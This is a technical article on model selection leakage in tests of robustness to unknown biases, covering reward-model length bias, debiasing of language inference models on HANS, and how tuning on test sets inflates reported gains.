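# Model selection leakage in tests of robustness to unknown biases: evidence from language inference and domain generalization, and its lessons for reward models

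## What is model selection leakage, and why are tests of unknown biases exposed to it?

Model selection leakage is the use of information from the test distribution, usually test set scores, to choose among trained models. It matters most in research on methods meant to protect models against unknown biases. A bias here is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about (also called a "shortcut" or "spurious feature"). It is unknown if neither the training method nor the people tuning it have any information about it. Researchers test these methods on data where a particular bias no longer predicts the answer. If they also use that data to choose a method's settings, they are using information about the bias, so it is no longer unknown.

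Most of the evidence on this comes from text and image classifiers. The same question now arises for reward models, which are a convenient running example.

### Reward models and length bias

A reward model is a model trained on human or AI preferences to score responses, and its scores then guide the training or selection of a language model's outputs. It learns from pairs. For a prompt $x$, a person or an AI judge compares two responses and marks one as chosen, $y_c$, and the other as rejected, $y_r$. The usual design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives in full, takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs a single score $r(x,y)$, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

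$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log P$ over all the pairs. Minimising average error on the training data like this, with no debiasing, is standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimization (ERM).

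That loss does not distinguish a good reason for a preference from a feature that happens to correlate with it. If chosen responses tend to be longer, a model can lower its loss by scoring long responses higher. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this in three preference datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. The rule "the longer response wins" agrees with the recorded preference in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), 59.6% in Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogues). These correlations with length are modest, but the reward models trained on the data relied on length much more. Across eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. When the team then trained a language model against the WebGPT reward model, its average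 output grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared outputs of similar length.

Length is not purely a bias, since a longer answer can be more informative. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) therefore hold correctness fixed. They give a reward model a correct and an incorrect answer to a school maths problem, then repeat the test with the correct answer padded from an average of 171 words to 477. A model without length bias picks the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older reward model did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data against verbosity, had overcorrected and did worse when it was padded. Debiasing can therefore go too far, and somebody has to choose how much to do.

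### Training, validation and test sets

Brian Ripley's 1996 textbook, quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is the Difference Between Test and Validation Datasets?*, describes the standard split of data into three sets: a training set for fitting the model's parameters, a validation set for tuning choices such as the size of a network, and a test set "used only to assess the performance of a fully-specified classifier".

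Model selection means choosing among models trained with different hyperparameters or random seeds, among checkpoints, or among variants of the method's design. Hyperparameters are settings chosen by the experimenter rather than by the training algorithm, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) or the weight on a debiasing term. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved during training. Random seeds determine the starting values of new weights and the order of the data, so two runs with different seeds give different models. In a typical example, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes searching over ten learning rates for each base model, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and selecting the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

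This works well when the validation and test sets come from the same source, because a model that does better on one usually does better on the other. Even reusing the test set seems to do little harm in that setting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, where entrants repeatedly check their scores on a public holdout, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

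### The validation dilemma

Suppose a team adds a debiasing method to its reward model and has to choose its strength $\lambda$, where zero means no debiasing. A validation set held out from the training pairs is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same source as the training data and so has the same bias towards long responses. But the team wants to improve performance out-of-distribution, on data where the relation between features and labels differs.

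Let $p$ be the share of validation pairs in which the longer response is the preferred one. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on those pairs, and $d$ its accuracy on the pairs where the shorter response is preferred. Validation accuracy is $pa + (1-p)d$. On a test set where length carries no information, half the pairs go each way and accuracy is $(a+d)/2$. Debiasing typically lowers $a$ and raises $d$. With invented numbers and $p = 0.8$:

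| | Longer preferred ($a$) | Shorter preferred ($d$) | Validation | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90% | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| Debiased | 80% | 70% | 78% | 75% |

The debiased model scores ten points higher on the balanced test. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, rises from 40% to 70%. But it scores lower on the validation set, so a team with only that set would reject it.

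More generally, the balanced test score improves whenever the gain in $d$ exceeds the loss in $a$, while the validation score improves only when the gain exceeds $p/(1-p)$ times the loss. That factor is 4 at $p = 0.8$ and 19 at $p = 0.95$. For the tilts that Singhal and colleagues measured, it is only 1.3 to 1.7, so on this simple account length should cause a fairly mild version of the problem. There is no dilemma if debiasing does no harm on the pairs where the bias is right.

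Their experiments still show the problem. They balanced the training pairs by length, discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. Evaluation accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, from 70% to 61.9% on Stack and from 80% to 73.1% on RLCD, so anyone selecting on accuracy would have rejected balancing all three times. Yet on Stack, the language model trained against the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers and won 57% of simulated comparisons with the one trained against the standard reward model. On RLCD it won only 44%. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect having fewer training pairs. Another intervention added pairs that rank a prompt's rejected response above the chosen response to a different prompt. It weakened the link with length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

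In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) give a small theorem for the general case. It concerns a linear model with some features whose relation to the target stays the same and others whose relation to it changes between training and test. Letting the model use one more of the changeable features lowers its in-distribution error and, if the change is large enough, raises its out-of-distribution error. They found the same pattern on real datasets and concluded that in-distribution validation is "ill-suited for early stopping as well as model selection" there. Earlier studies had mostly found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together across models. Teney and colleagues attribute this to mild shifts and a narrow sample of models. Their explanation seems plausible, and it means that the size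 of the shift matters a great deal.

Tests of debiasing are deliberately severe. Many use a challenge set, a test set built so that a model relying on a particular bias gives wrong answers. A challenge set for length bias could consist of pairs in which the better response is always the shorter one. HANS, the best-known challenge set in language inference, targets word overlap. The benefit of debiasing shows up on data like these, and often the test set is the only such data available.

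*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that almost all published methods for VQA-CP, a visual question answering benchmark in which models answer questions about images, used the test set for model selection. The benchmark had a training set and a shifted test set but no official validation set, and held-out training data could not replace one because it would not reflect the shift. The paper's own sweep of a simple regulariser shows how much selecting on the test set can raise test accuracy. At strengths of 0, 5 and 12, accuracy was 64.7%, 59.3% and 54.2% on held-out training data, but 38.8%, 51.2% and 55.4% on the shifted test set. Selecting on held-out training data would therefore lead to a strength of 0, while selecting on the test set would lead to 12. Much of the rise in test accuracy came from yes/no and number questions, where answering against the training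 pattern improves accuracy.

### How the information gets through

Debiasing strength is the most obvious route, but any choice made by looking at test scores will do:

- Tuning the debiasing strength, or any other hyperparameter that controls how hard the method pushes against easy features.
- Stopping early. The balance between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy shifts within a single run, so taking the checkpoint with the best test score works much like tuning the strength.
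- Choosing a seed. Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, trained the language model BERT five times on language inference, changing only the seed. The standard deviation was 0.2 points in-distribution and 4.2 points on HANS. Validation scores barely separate those runs, while the challenge set separates them easily.
- Choosing among method variants. A team might try three ways of spotting biased training examples and keep the one that helped most on the challenge set. This tends to happen before the official experiments start, and then it leaves no trace in the table of hyperparameters.
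- Choosing which benchmark to report. If a method helps on two challenge sets out of five and the paper covers those two, the selection has taken place among the test sets themselves.

Leakage can also happen more slowly, across a whole field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when many groups try to improve on one benchmark, the techniques that survive are those suited to it, much as if everyone had shared a validation set. Even a newcomer who never looks at the test scores inherits those techniques.

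Picking the best of $k$ candidates conveys at most $\log_2 k$ bits about the test set, so a search over ten debiasing strengths and five seeds yields under six bits. Even so few bits can indicate how strongly to discourage the model from relying on easy features on this test, which is most of what matters for many debiasing methods.

### Leakage is not contamination

Contamination means that test items enter the training data, either word for word or reworded. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from leakage through the evaluator, which can happen when someone queries the same holdout repeatedly. One of its tasks isolates this second kind of leakage by using noise as features and coin flips as labels. A score reliably above 50% can then come only from fitting those particular labels, and the advantage disappears on new ones.

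Usage varies, and *FictionalQA* (2025) defines contamination to include the leaking of "other information about the test set" into training, which would arguably cover selection too. The two should be kept apart because they need different remedies. Searching the training data can expose contamination, and so can testing on new items of the same kind. A search won't reveal model selection leakage, because no test item was in the training data, and new items of the same kind may not reveal it either. If a team chose $\lambda$ on pairs where the shorter response is better, that $\lambda$ will probably do well on newly written pairs of that kind, because the improvement is real but specific to that bias.

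This is also why the Kaggle result is only partly reassuring. It concerns overfitting to particular examples, which a new sample from the same source can reveal. Selecting a model on a challenge set also fits it to the way the test distribution differs from the training distribution, and a larger test set does not prevent that. A single final test on a bias that played no part in training, tuning or design would reveal this second kind of overfitting.

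### What a tuned result can support

Tuning a method on a challenge set for bias B gives it information about B, even if B appears nowhere in the training loss. The result is therefore evidence about a known bias. That evidence may be good, and the method may be useful, but the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a bias that nobody had looked for.

Honda and colleagues trace how this problem became easy to miss in language understanding. Early debiasing methods needed someone to identify the bias in the training data. Later methods dropped that requirement and addressed "unknown" shortcuts, but their developers still tuned them on out-of-distribution data built around shortcuts people had already identified. Tuning on a separate validation set with the bias broken in the same way avoids using the test items, but it still gives developers the same information about B.

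One defence of using information about a bias to select models is that comparisons stay fair when every method is selected this way. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) gives fairness as its reason for selecting models with group labels, which mark each example's subgroup, for every method it compares, including those that train without the labels. This is reasonable for ranking methods on a bias when all of them were selected using information about it. Whether the ranking would hold for a new bias has to be tested separately.

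A better defence is that a strength tuned on one bias might suit others. This may be true, especially within a bias family, a group of biases that share a mechanism, such as those to do with length or with flattery. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters and a preference for many paragraphs by counting line breaks. If a method is tuned on the first bias and tested on the second, the test bias is new but similar to the one used for tuning.

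*Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (2021) shows how to test the two claims separately. In its example, the training data come from two hospitals, and the hospital a patient attended predicts the diagnosis. One test set reverses that relation to measure resistance to the known bias. Another comes from a third hospital, absent from both training and validation. This second set is closer to a test of unknown bias, but its results are harder to interpret, since accuracy may fall simply because the data look different.

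Researchers can still learn something useful by selecting a model on test data if they disclose it. In oracle selection, they choose the model that scores best on data from the test distribution and say that they did so, as the domain generalization suite DomainBed does. The result estimates how well a method could do if someone already knew which patterns in the training data would no longer hold in the test.

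## How much can choosing on the test set inflate a reported gain?

Suppose a team trains a reward model at 20 debiasing strengths, scores each version on preference pairs where length no longer predicts the better response, and reports the best score. Call the length bias $T$. Readers want to know how well the method would handle a new bias $U$, perhaps flattery, that played no part in training, tuning or design.

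For a setting $j$, let $M_T(j)$ be the measured score on the test set. Let $S_T(j)$ be the true score, meaning the average over endless test items of the same kind and endless retrainings with new seeds, and let $S_U(j)$ be the true score on the fresh bias. If $j^*$ is the setting with the highest measured score, then

$$M_T(j^*) - S_U(j^*) = \underbrace{\big[M_T(j^*) - S_T(j^*)\big]}_{\text{selection on noise}} + \underbrace{\big[S_T(j^*) - S_U(j^*)\big]}_{\text{bias-specific fit}}$$

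Choosing a setting on the test set inflates its score in two ways. Test scores are noisy, so the setting with the highest score has usually benefited from chance. The chosen setting also suits the particular bias in that test, and the setting that works best against a bias toward length may not work best against a bias toward flattery.

The test for $U$ may also be harder or easier for every model, so comparing gains over standard training makes more sense than comparing raw scores. But comparing gains adds another source of inflation, unequal tuning. A reported gain is the method's score minus the baseline's, so if a team tunes its own method with 20 runs and the baseline with one, part of the gain comes from the extra 19 runs.

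### Selection on noise

Take the extreme case where the debiasing strength makes no difference. All $k$ settings have the same true score, and their measured scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average the best of them then beats the truth by $c_k\sigma$, where

$$c_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

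and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. (The integrand weights each value $x$ by the chance that one of the $k$ draws lands there and the other $k-1$ fall below it.) For 20 settings $c_k$ is about 1.87, so the winner looks 1.87 standard deviations too good.

| Settings tried | $c_k$ | Inflation if $\sigma$ = 0.28 points | Inflation if $\sigma$ = 2.5 points |
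|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.7 | 6.3 |

The size of the noise affects the inflation much more than the number of settings does. Trying 100 settings instead of 20 increases the inflation by only about a third.

The smaller value of $\sigma$ in the table is the sampling noise on a large test set. With $n$ independent items and accuracy $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 0.28 points for 30,000 items at 65%. The best of 20 settings then looks half a point too good. On 1,000 items, it would look 2.8 points too good. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that sampling error shrinks with the square root of the test set's size, so it causes little concern at ten thousand items or more.

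Half a point is probably an overestimate, because the team scores all 20 settings on the same items and similar models tend to get the same items wrong. Luck that all the settings share can't help one of them win. If the noise in any two settings' scores has correlation $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

The larger value of $\sigma$ represents variation from retraining. If a new seed typically moves the score by 2.5 points and the team trains each setting once, the best of 20 settings scores about 4.7 points too high. With the seed-to-seed spread of 4.2 points that Honda and colleagues found on HANS, the inflation would be nearly 8 points. Averaging over seeds reduces it, but a bigger test set doesn't. With five seeds per setting, the standard deviation falls from 2.5 points to 1.1 and the inflation from 4.7 to 2.1.

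The winning run may really be 4.7 points better than average on this kind of item, and it would then do about as well on fresh items of the same kind. If the team releases that particular trained model, its score is accurate. But papers usually make claims about a method, and the winning score overstates the method's performance, because someone who retrains with the same settings and a new seed should expect the average score.

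The formula above understates the noise when test items are written from templates, because a model that gets one item from a template right will tend to get the others right too. Suppose the 30,000 items come from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 items each. If the correlation between items from the same template is only 0.1, the 30,000 items carry about as much information as 300 independent ones. The standard deviation rises from 0.28 to 2.8 points, and the best of 20 looks about 5 points better than it is. The 5-point figure applies to claims about templates of that general kind, while the original half point is right for a claim about only those 30 templates.

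### How bad is this in practice?

Statisticians have long known about the problem, but Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that it could be large enough to mislead. They generated a thousand datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each using cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the data to estimate the error). The estimated error kept falling as tuning went on, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the tuning had started to fit chance features of the sample.

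They also compared two versions of the same classifier on thirteen real datasets. The simple version had one scale setting for all the input features, and the flexible version had a separate scale for each. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. But the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible one was clearly better on only one, because having more settings to tune made it easier to fit noise. On a heart disease dataset, the flexible version had the better cross-validation score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

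When Cawley and Talbot tuned two settings once on all the data and then split it for testing, the measured error was too low on all thirteen datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 points. This bias was often about as large as the differences between competing algorithms.

These were small datasets, many with only a few hundred training examples. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied the problem more broadly by reanalysing runs from seven earlier studies. They checked whether the final choice did worse on test data than a setting that had ranked first earlier in the search. Among runs where tuning had brought some improvement, about 60% showed no such loss, but in about 10% the final choice was worse than even the starting point. Larger datasets and repeated cross-validation both reduced the problem.

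To test whether years of reuse had made results on standard benchmarks unreliable, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one. A decade of overfitting to the original test sets could explain these drops, but they may also have other causes.

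They split the drop into three parts: an adaptivity gap from tuning on the old test set, a distribution gap from differences between the old and new images, and sampling error. Sampling error was too small to explain the drop. Later models lost less than earlier ones, whereas an adaptivity gap should have made them lose more, because they had benefited from more tuning on the old images. Each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the models kept nearly the same ranking.

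The distribution gap was a better explanation. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet set, all with correct labels, that differed in how readily crowd workers had matched the images to their labels. Average accuracy ranged from 12 points below that on the original test set to 2 points above it. They noted, however, that the comparison between models would not reveal the effect of tuning on a test set if any amount of tuning lowered every model's accuracy on new data by the same fixed amount.

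Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) could check for that, because in most of the 120 Kaggle competitions they examined in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, the public and final test items were random portions of the same data. Even among the top submissions, possible overfitting typically accounted for less than one point of accuracy. Some of the exceptions had tiny test sets, where selection on noise should be large. One sentiment contest, for example, had 400 public items and 100 final ones. In other exceptions, the organisers had not split the data at random, so something like bias-specific fit can appear. A contest on decoding brain activity, for instance, divided the test data by human subject.

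In the newest measurement, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and language benchmarks. In each run they drew a new random split, trained models with 30 hyperparameter settings, and compared the setting that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set added 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another.

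For 30 equally good settings, the formula above predicts an inflation of 2.04 standard deviations. Fregonara and colleagues found about half a standard deviation on the image and signal benchmarks and 0.7 to 1.0 on the language ones, measured against the variation between whole runs. These smaller values are roughly what one would expect when settings differ in quality and share much of the random error in their scores. The CIFAR-10 gain also looked like noise, since on a separately collected set of 2,000 images, the settings chosen on the test set had no detectable advantage over those chosen on validation data.

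In theory, the inflation can be much larger. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) cites the known worst case for tasks with two possible answers. Someone who designs $k$ classifiers, each after seeing the scores of the last, can build one whose score on $n$ items is too high by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. The paper shows that having many classes lowers this worst case considerably. ImageNet has a thousand classes, which may partly explain why reusing its test set has inflated scores so little. A reward model benchmark lacks this protection because a preference pair has only two possible outcomes.

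Reporting several scores may weaken the protection further. One popular explanation for why public benchmarks have held up well is that researchers mostly react to clear new records, which reveals little about the test items. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that this protection can fail when a benchmark has many criteria, because many more submissions can then set a record on at least one of them. They simulated attacks on four language model benchmarks. When the attacker saw feedback on separate tasks, its model ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. Reward model tests that report length, flattery and formatting separately also give feedback on several criteria. But most of these attacks used over 32,000 submissions, and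 Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

When a test set is large and its items are independent, selecting on noise usually inflates a reported gain by a point or less. The inflation becomes serious when the test set is small, when its items come from a few templates, or when retraining moves the score by several points. At least one of these conditions often holds for challenge sets.

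### Fitting the choice to one bias

With unlimited test items and seeds, the team would face no noise and would know the true score of every setting on $T$. The numbers below are invented, but their pattern is plausible. Pushing the model harder away from easy features keeps raising its score on a test where the easy feature always points to the wrong answer, but on another bias the same push may eventually remove features that the model needs.

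| Debiasing strength | True accuracy on $T$ | True accuracy on $U$ | Gain on $T$ | Gain on $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 55% | 55% | | |
| 1 | 61% | 59% | +6 | +4 |
| 2 | 66% | 62% | +11 | +7 |
| 3 | 70% | 61% | +15 | +6 |
| 4 | 73% | 57% | +18 | +2 |
| 5 | 75% | 52% | +20 | −3 |

The team chooses a strength of 5 and reports a gain of 20 points on $T$. On the fresh bias $U$, the method does 3 points worse than standard training, so the report overstates the gain by 23 points. At a strength of 2, the best setting for $U$, the gap between the two gains would still be 4 points because the method suits $T$ better. The other 19 points come from choosing the strength on $T$.

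A larger test set can make the problem slightly worse here. A team with a perfect test would pick strength 5 every time, but noise in a small test might lead it to pick 3 or 4, which do better on $U$. Trying fewer settings isn't a reliable defence either. Selecting on noise inflates a gain substantially only after many attempts, but a team that tried only strengths 0 and 5 would still get the same 23-point overstatement.

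There is no general formula for the size of bias-specific fit, because it depends on how accuracy on $T$ relates to accuracy on $U$. It may be small if $T$ and $U$ belong to the same bias family, and the overstatement could be negative if the method works better on $U$. Scores on $T$ alone are not enough to determine either quantity.

This is why reassuring results from ordinary test sets don't show that choosing on a shifted test set is safe. The main counterargument, from *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, is that a shifted test set increases the danger, because the settings that suit it are probably far from those that suit the training data. In the Kaggle competitions with random splits and the experiments by Fregonara and colleagues, all the data come from one source, so bias-specific fit is zero by design and only selection on noise can be measured.

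The rebuilt image benchmarks are a harder case for this reply, because the new images differed from the old ones enough to lower some models' accuracy by 15 points, and the ranking still held. This is some evidence that choices made on one distribution usually carry over to another, but for a fairly benign kind of shift. Recht and colleagues were trying to reproduce the original distribution, not to reverse any feature that the models relied on. Ordinary image classifiers also have no setting that, like a debiasing strength, is meant to trade accuracy on one distribution for accuracy on another.

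A choice can suit one part of a test and not another. In the visual question answering sweep described earlier, raising the regulariser's strength from 5 to 12 improved overall test accuracy but lowered accuracy on questions with open-ended answers from 46.0% to 44.2%.

### Unequal tuning

The useless method's 20 settings all perform exactly as well as standard training. If the team compares the best of the method's 20 runs with a single run of standard training, the expected gain is $1.87\sigma$, or 4.7 points when the standard deviation between retraining runs, $\sigma$, is 2.5 points. If the team also uses the best of 20 runs for standard training, the expected gain is zero.

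Fregonara and colleagues measured how tuning on the test set affects the rankings of eight models on each of five benchmarks, 40 cases in all. A model tuned on the test set overtook at least one rival in 18 cases when its rivals kept settings chosen on validation data. When they tuned every model on the test set, a model changed rank in only 2 cases, and the top model on each benchmark stayed the same. They conclude that comparisons among test-tuned models can still be meaningful if everyone discloses the practice.

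Some of the benefit of tuning is real, since a better learning rate also improves the baseline on new data. This makes unequal tuning harder to spot. Fregonara and colleagues cite work by Brigato and colleagues in which a standard image classifier outperformed several specialised methods after just its learning rate, weight decay and batch size were tuned on validation data. A team that doesn't tune its baseline in this way will overstate its method's gain even if it never looks at the test set.

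Giving every method the same treatment helps, but it doesn't always make the comparison fair. Cawley and Talbot examined a shortcut that was common on their thirteen datasets, which is to tune on the first five random splits and use the median settings for all the splits. When they tuned separately for every split, three classifiers were statistically indistinguishable. When they used the shortcut for only one of the three, it became significantly better than the others, a difference they call "entirely spurious". When they used it for all three, it still helped that classifier significantly more than one of the others on five of the thirteen datasets. In a further experiment, the shortcut did most to hide the weakness of the least reliable tuning procedures.

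Choosing on the test set can also inflate a gain when two methods get equal numbers of runs but one method's scores vary more. Suppose a debiasing method and standard training have the same true score, with seed-to-seed standard deviations of 4 points and 1 point. The best of 20 runs would, on average, score 7.5 points above the true score for the debiasing method and 1.9 points above it for standard training. The paper would then report a gain of 5.6 points where none exists.

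Equal tuning also does not remove bias-specific fit. In the table above, another 20 seeds of standard training would not change its true accuracy of 55% on $T$, because it has no debiasing strength to increase. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends tuning baselines as carefully as the proposed method. For a debiasing paper, that could mean giving standard training a crude setting to tune, such as early stopping at the checkpoint that scores best on $T$. If this baseline closes most of the gap to the debiasing method, much of the reported gain came from having something to tune on the test set.

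## What happened when language inference models were tuned on their challenge sets?

Natural language inference is a good place to look for model selection leakage. From 2019 onwards, several groups debiased BERT on the same training data and tested it on the same challenge set, HANS. Some of them also reported which data they used to choose their settings.

### The task, the training data and HANS

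A language inference model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The usual training set is MNLI, with 392,702 pairs. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label, as He, Zha and Wang (2019) describe in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. A quick way to write a contradiction is to negate the premise, so words like "not" and "never" came to predict contradiction. High word overlap between the two sentences came to predict entailment.

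In one study, He and colleagues trained a small classifier on hand-made features such as word overlap, negation and sentence length. It labelled 65.4% of MNLI's development pairs correctly. Always guessing the most common label gets 35.4%, and BERT gets about 84%.

Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built HANS in 2019 to catch models that rely on word overlap. They wrote sentence templates and filled them in to generate 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs, so overlap no longer predicts the label. The other half includes three kinds of trap:

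- The same words in a different order. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- A hypothesis that is a continuous stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- A hypothesis that is a complete clause of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

HANS has two labels, so testers count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match scores exactly 50%. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) reports that standard BERT, over six runs, got 98.1% of the entailed pairs right but only 26.7% of the others, for an average of 62.4%. Debiasing raises the score mostly by making the model answer "entailment" less often, which can also make it misclassify more of the entailed pairs.

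HANS has no development set, so anyone tuning a method for it faces the validation dilemma.

### How the debiasing methods work

Most of the methods begin with a bias-only model, a weak classifier meant to capture the shortcut and little else. For HANS, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, gave a linear classifier five features, such as the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. For each example, this classifier outputs a probability $b_j$ for every label $j$. If it gives the correct label $y$ a high probability, the shortcut alone is probably enough to classify that example. The main model, which has its own probabilities $p_j$, then trains using the bias-only model's probabilities. At test time the researchers use only the main model.

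Reweighting, the simplest method, multiplies each example's loss by $1-b_y$, so an example that the bias-only model gets right with 90% confidence counts for a tenth as much as one it gets completely wrong. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, generalised the weight to $(1-b_y)^\gamma$ and called the result debiased focal loss. Ordinary reweighting is the case $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 3$ the 90% example counts for a thousandth as much, so $\gamma$ is a debiasing strength of the kind discussed earlier.

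A product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them to add up to one:

$$\hat p_j = \frac{p_j\, b_j}{\sum_k p_k\, b_k}$$

Training minimises $-\log \hat p_y$ but updates only the main model. Suppose the bias-only model gives entailment 90% and the other two labels 5% each. If the answer is entailment, the product already gives it 90% when the main model's prediction is uniform, so the main model has little left to learn. If the answer is neutral, the main model must give neutral more than 18 times the probability of entailment before the product ranks neutral higher. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut fails. Multiplying the two models' predictions combines the evidence correctly if the labels are equally common and the biased features are independent of the rest of the input given the label.

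The independence assumption can fail. In an artificial dataset that Clark and colleagues built to break it, the main model learned to recognise when the bias-only model was unreliable and to cancel it out. It then gave the label that the shortcut pointed to a 22.5% chance, where an unbiased model would have given it 33%. Their remedy, learned-mixin, lets the model decide how far to trust the shortcut on each example:

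$$\hat p_j \propto p_j\, b_j^{\,g(x)}, \qquad g(x) \ge 0$$

This is a product of experts when $g = 1$. When $g = 0$, the bias-only model has no effect and the main model can learn the shortcut, which sometimes happened. Learned-mixin+H therefore adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a weight $w$ times the entropy (the spread) of the bias-only part of the product. The penalty keeps $g$ away from zero, but somebody has to choose $w$.

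Confidence regularization, which Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed, keeps every example at full weight but makes the targets less certain. A "teacher" copy of the model trains normally and outputs probabilities $t_j$. The main model then learns to match the softened targets

$$s_j = \frac{t_j^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-b_y}}$$

If the teacher is 90% sure of entailment, the target for entailment stays at 90% when $b_y$ is zero and falls to 47% when $b_y$ is 0.8. The main model still learns the right answer on easy examples, but without becoming confident in it.

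### What the authors disclosed

Clark and colleagues wanted to assume no access to out-of-distribution examples when choosing $w$. They thought that a development set with a related but different shift would be a plausible way to tune it, but none of their datasets had one. They therefore followed earlier work on visual question answering and selected $w$ on the test set, which they called "an important caveat". They did no further tuning or early stopping of the main models.

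With BERT on HANS, tuning on the test set did not produce the best method:

| Method | Tuned on HANS? | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 62.40% |
| Learned-mixin | No | 64.00% |
| Learned-mixin+H | Yes | 66.15% |
| Product of experts | No | 67.92% |
| Reweighting | No | 69.19% |

The penalty appears to add about two points to learned-mixin, which still leaves it three points behind plain reweighting. Even when leakage lets a team pick the best version of its method, that version can do worse than a simpler method with nothing to tune.

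On other tests the penalty mattered much more. It raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 48.7% to 52.1%, and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on an adversarial reading comprehension test from 42.3 to 51.8. It's hard to know how much of these gains would remain if the weight were chosen without the test set. Clark and colleagues chose weights from 0.005 for one artificial dataset to 2.0 for reading comprehension, a 400-fold range, with 0.03 for HANS. Different tasks have losses on different scales, which may explain part of the range, but a weight borrowed from one task could be far off on another.

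In the reading comprehension experiment, information about the test also entered through the method's design. The test's makers added distractor sentences that never repeat a pronoun or number from the question. Clark and colleagues tried a bias-only model that looks for sentences sharing words with the question, and a second version that ignores pronouns and numbers. The second version, which matched how the test was built, led to a score of 51.8, against 48.3 for the first. This is legitimate in a paper about known biases, but a reader who checked only how Clark and colleagues tuned $w$ would miss it.

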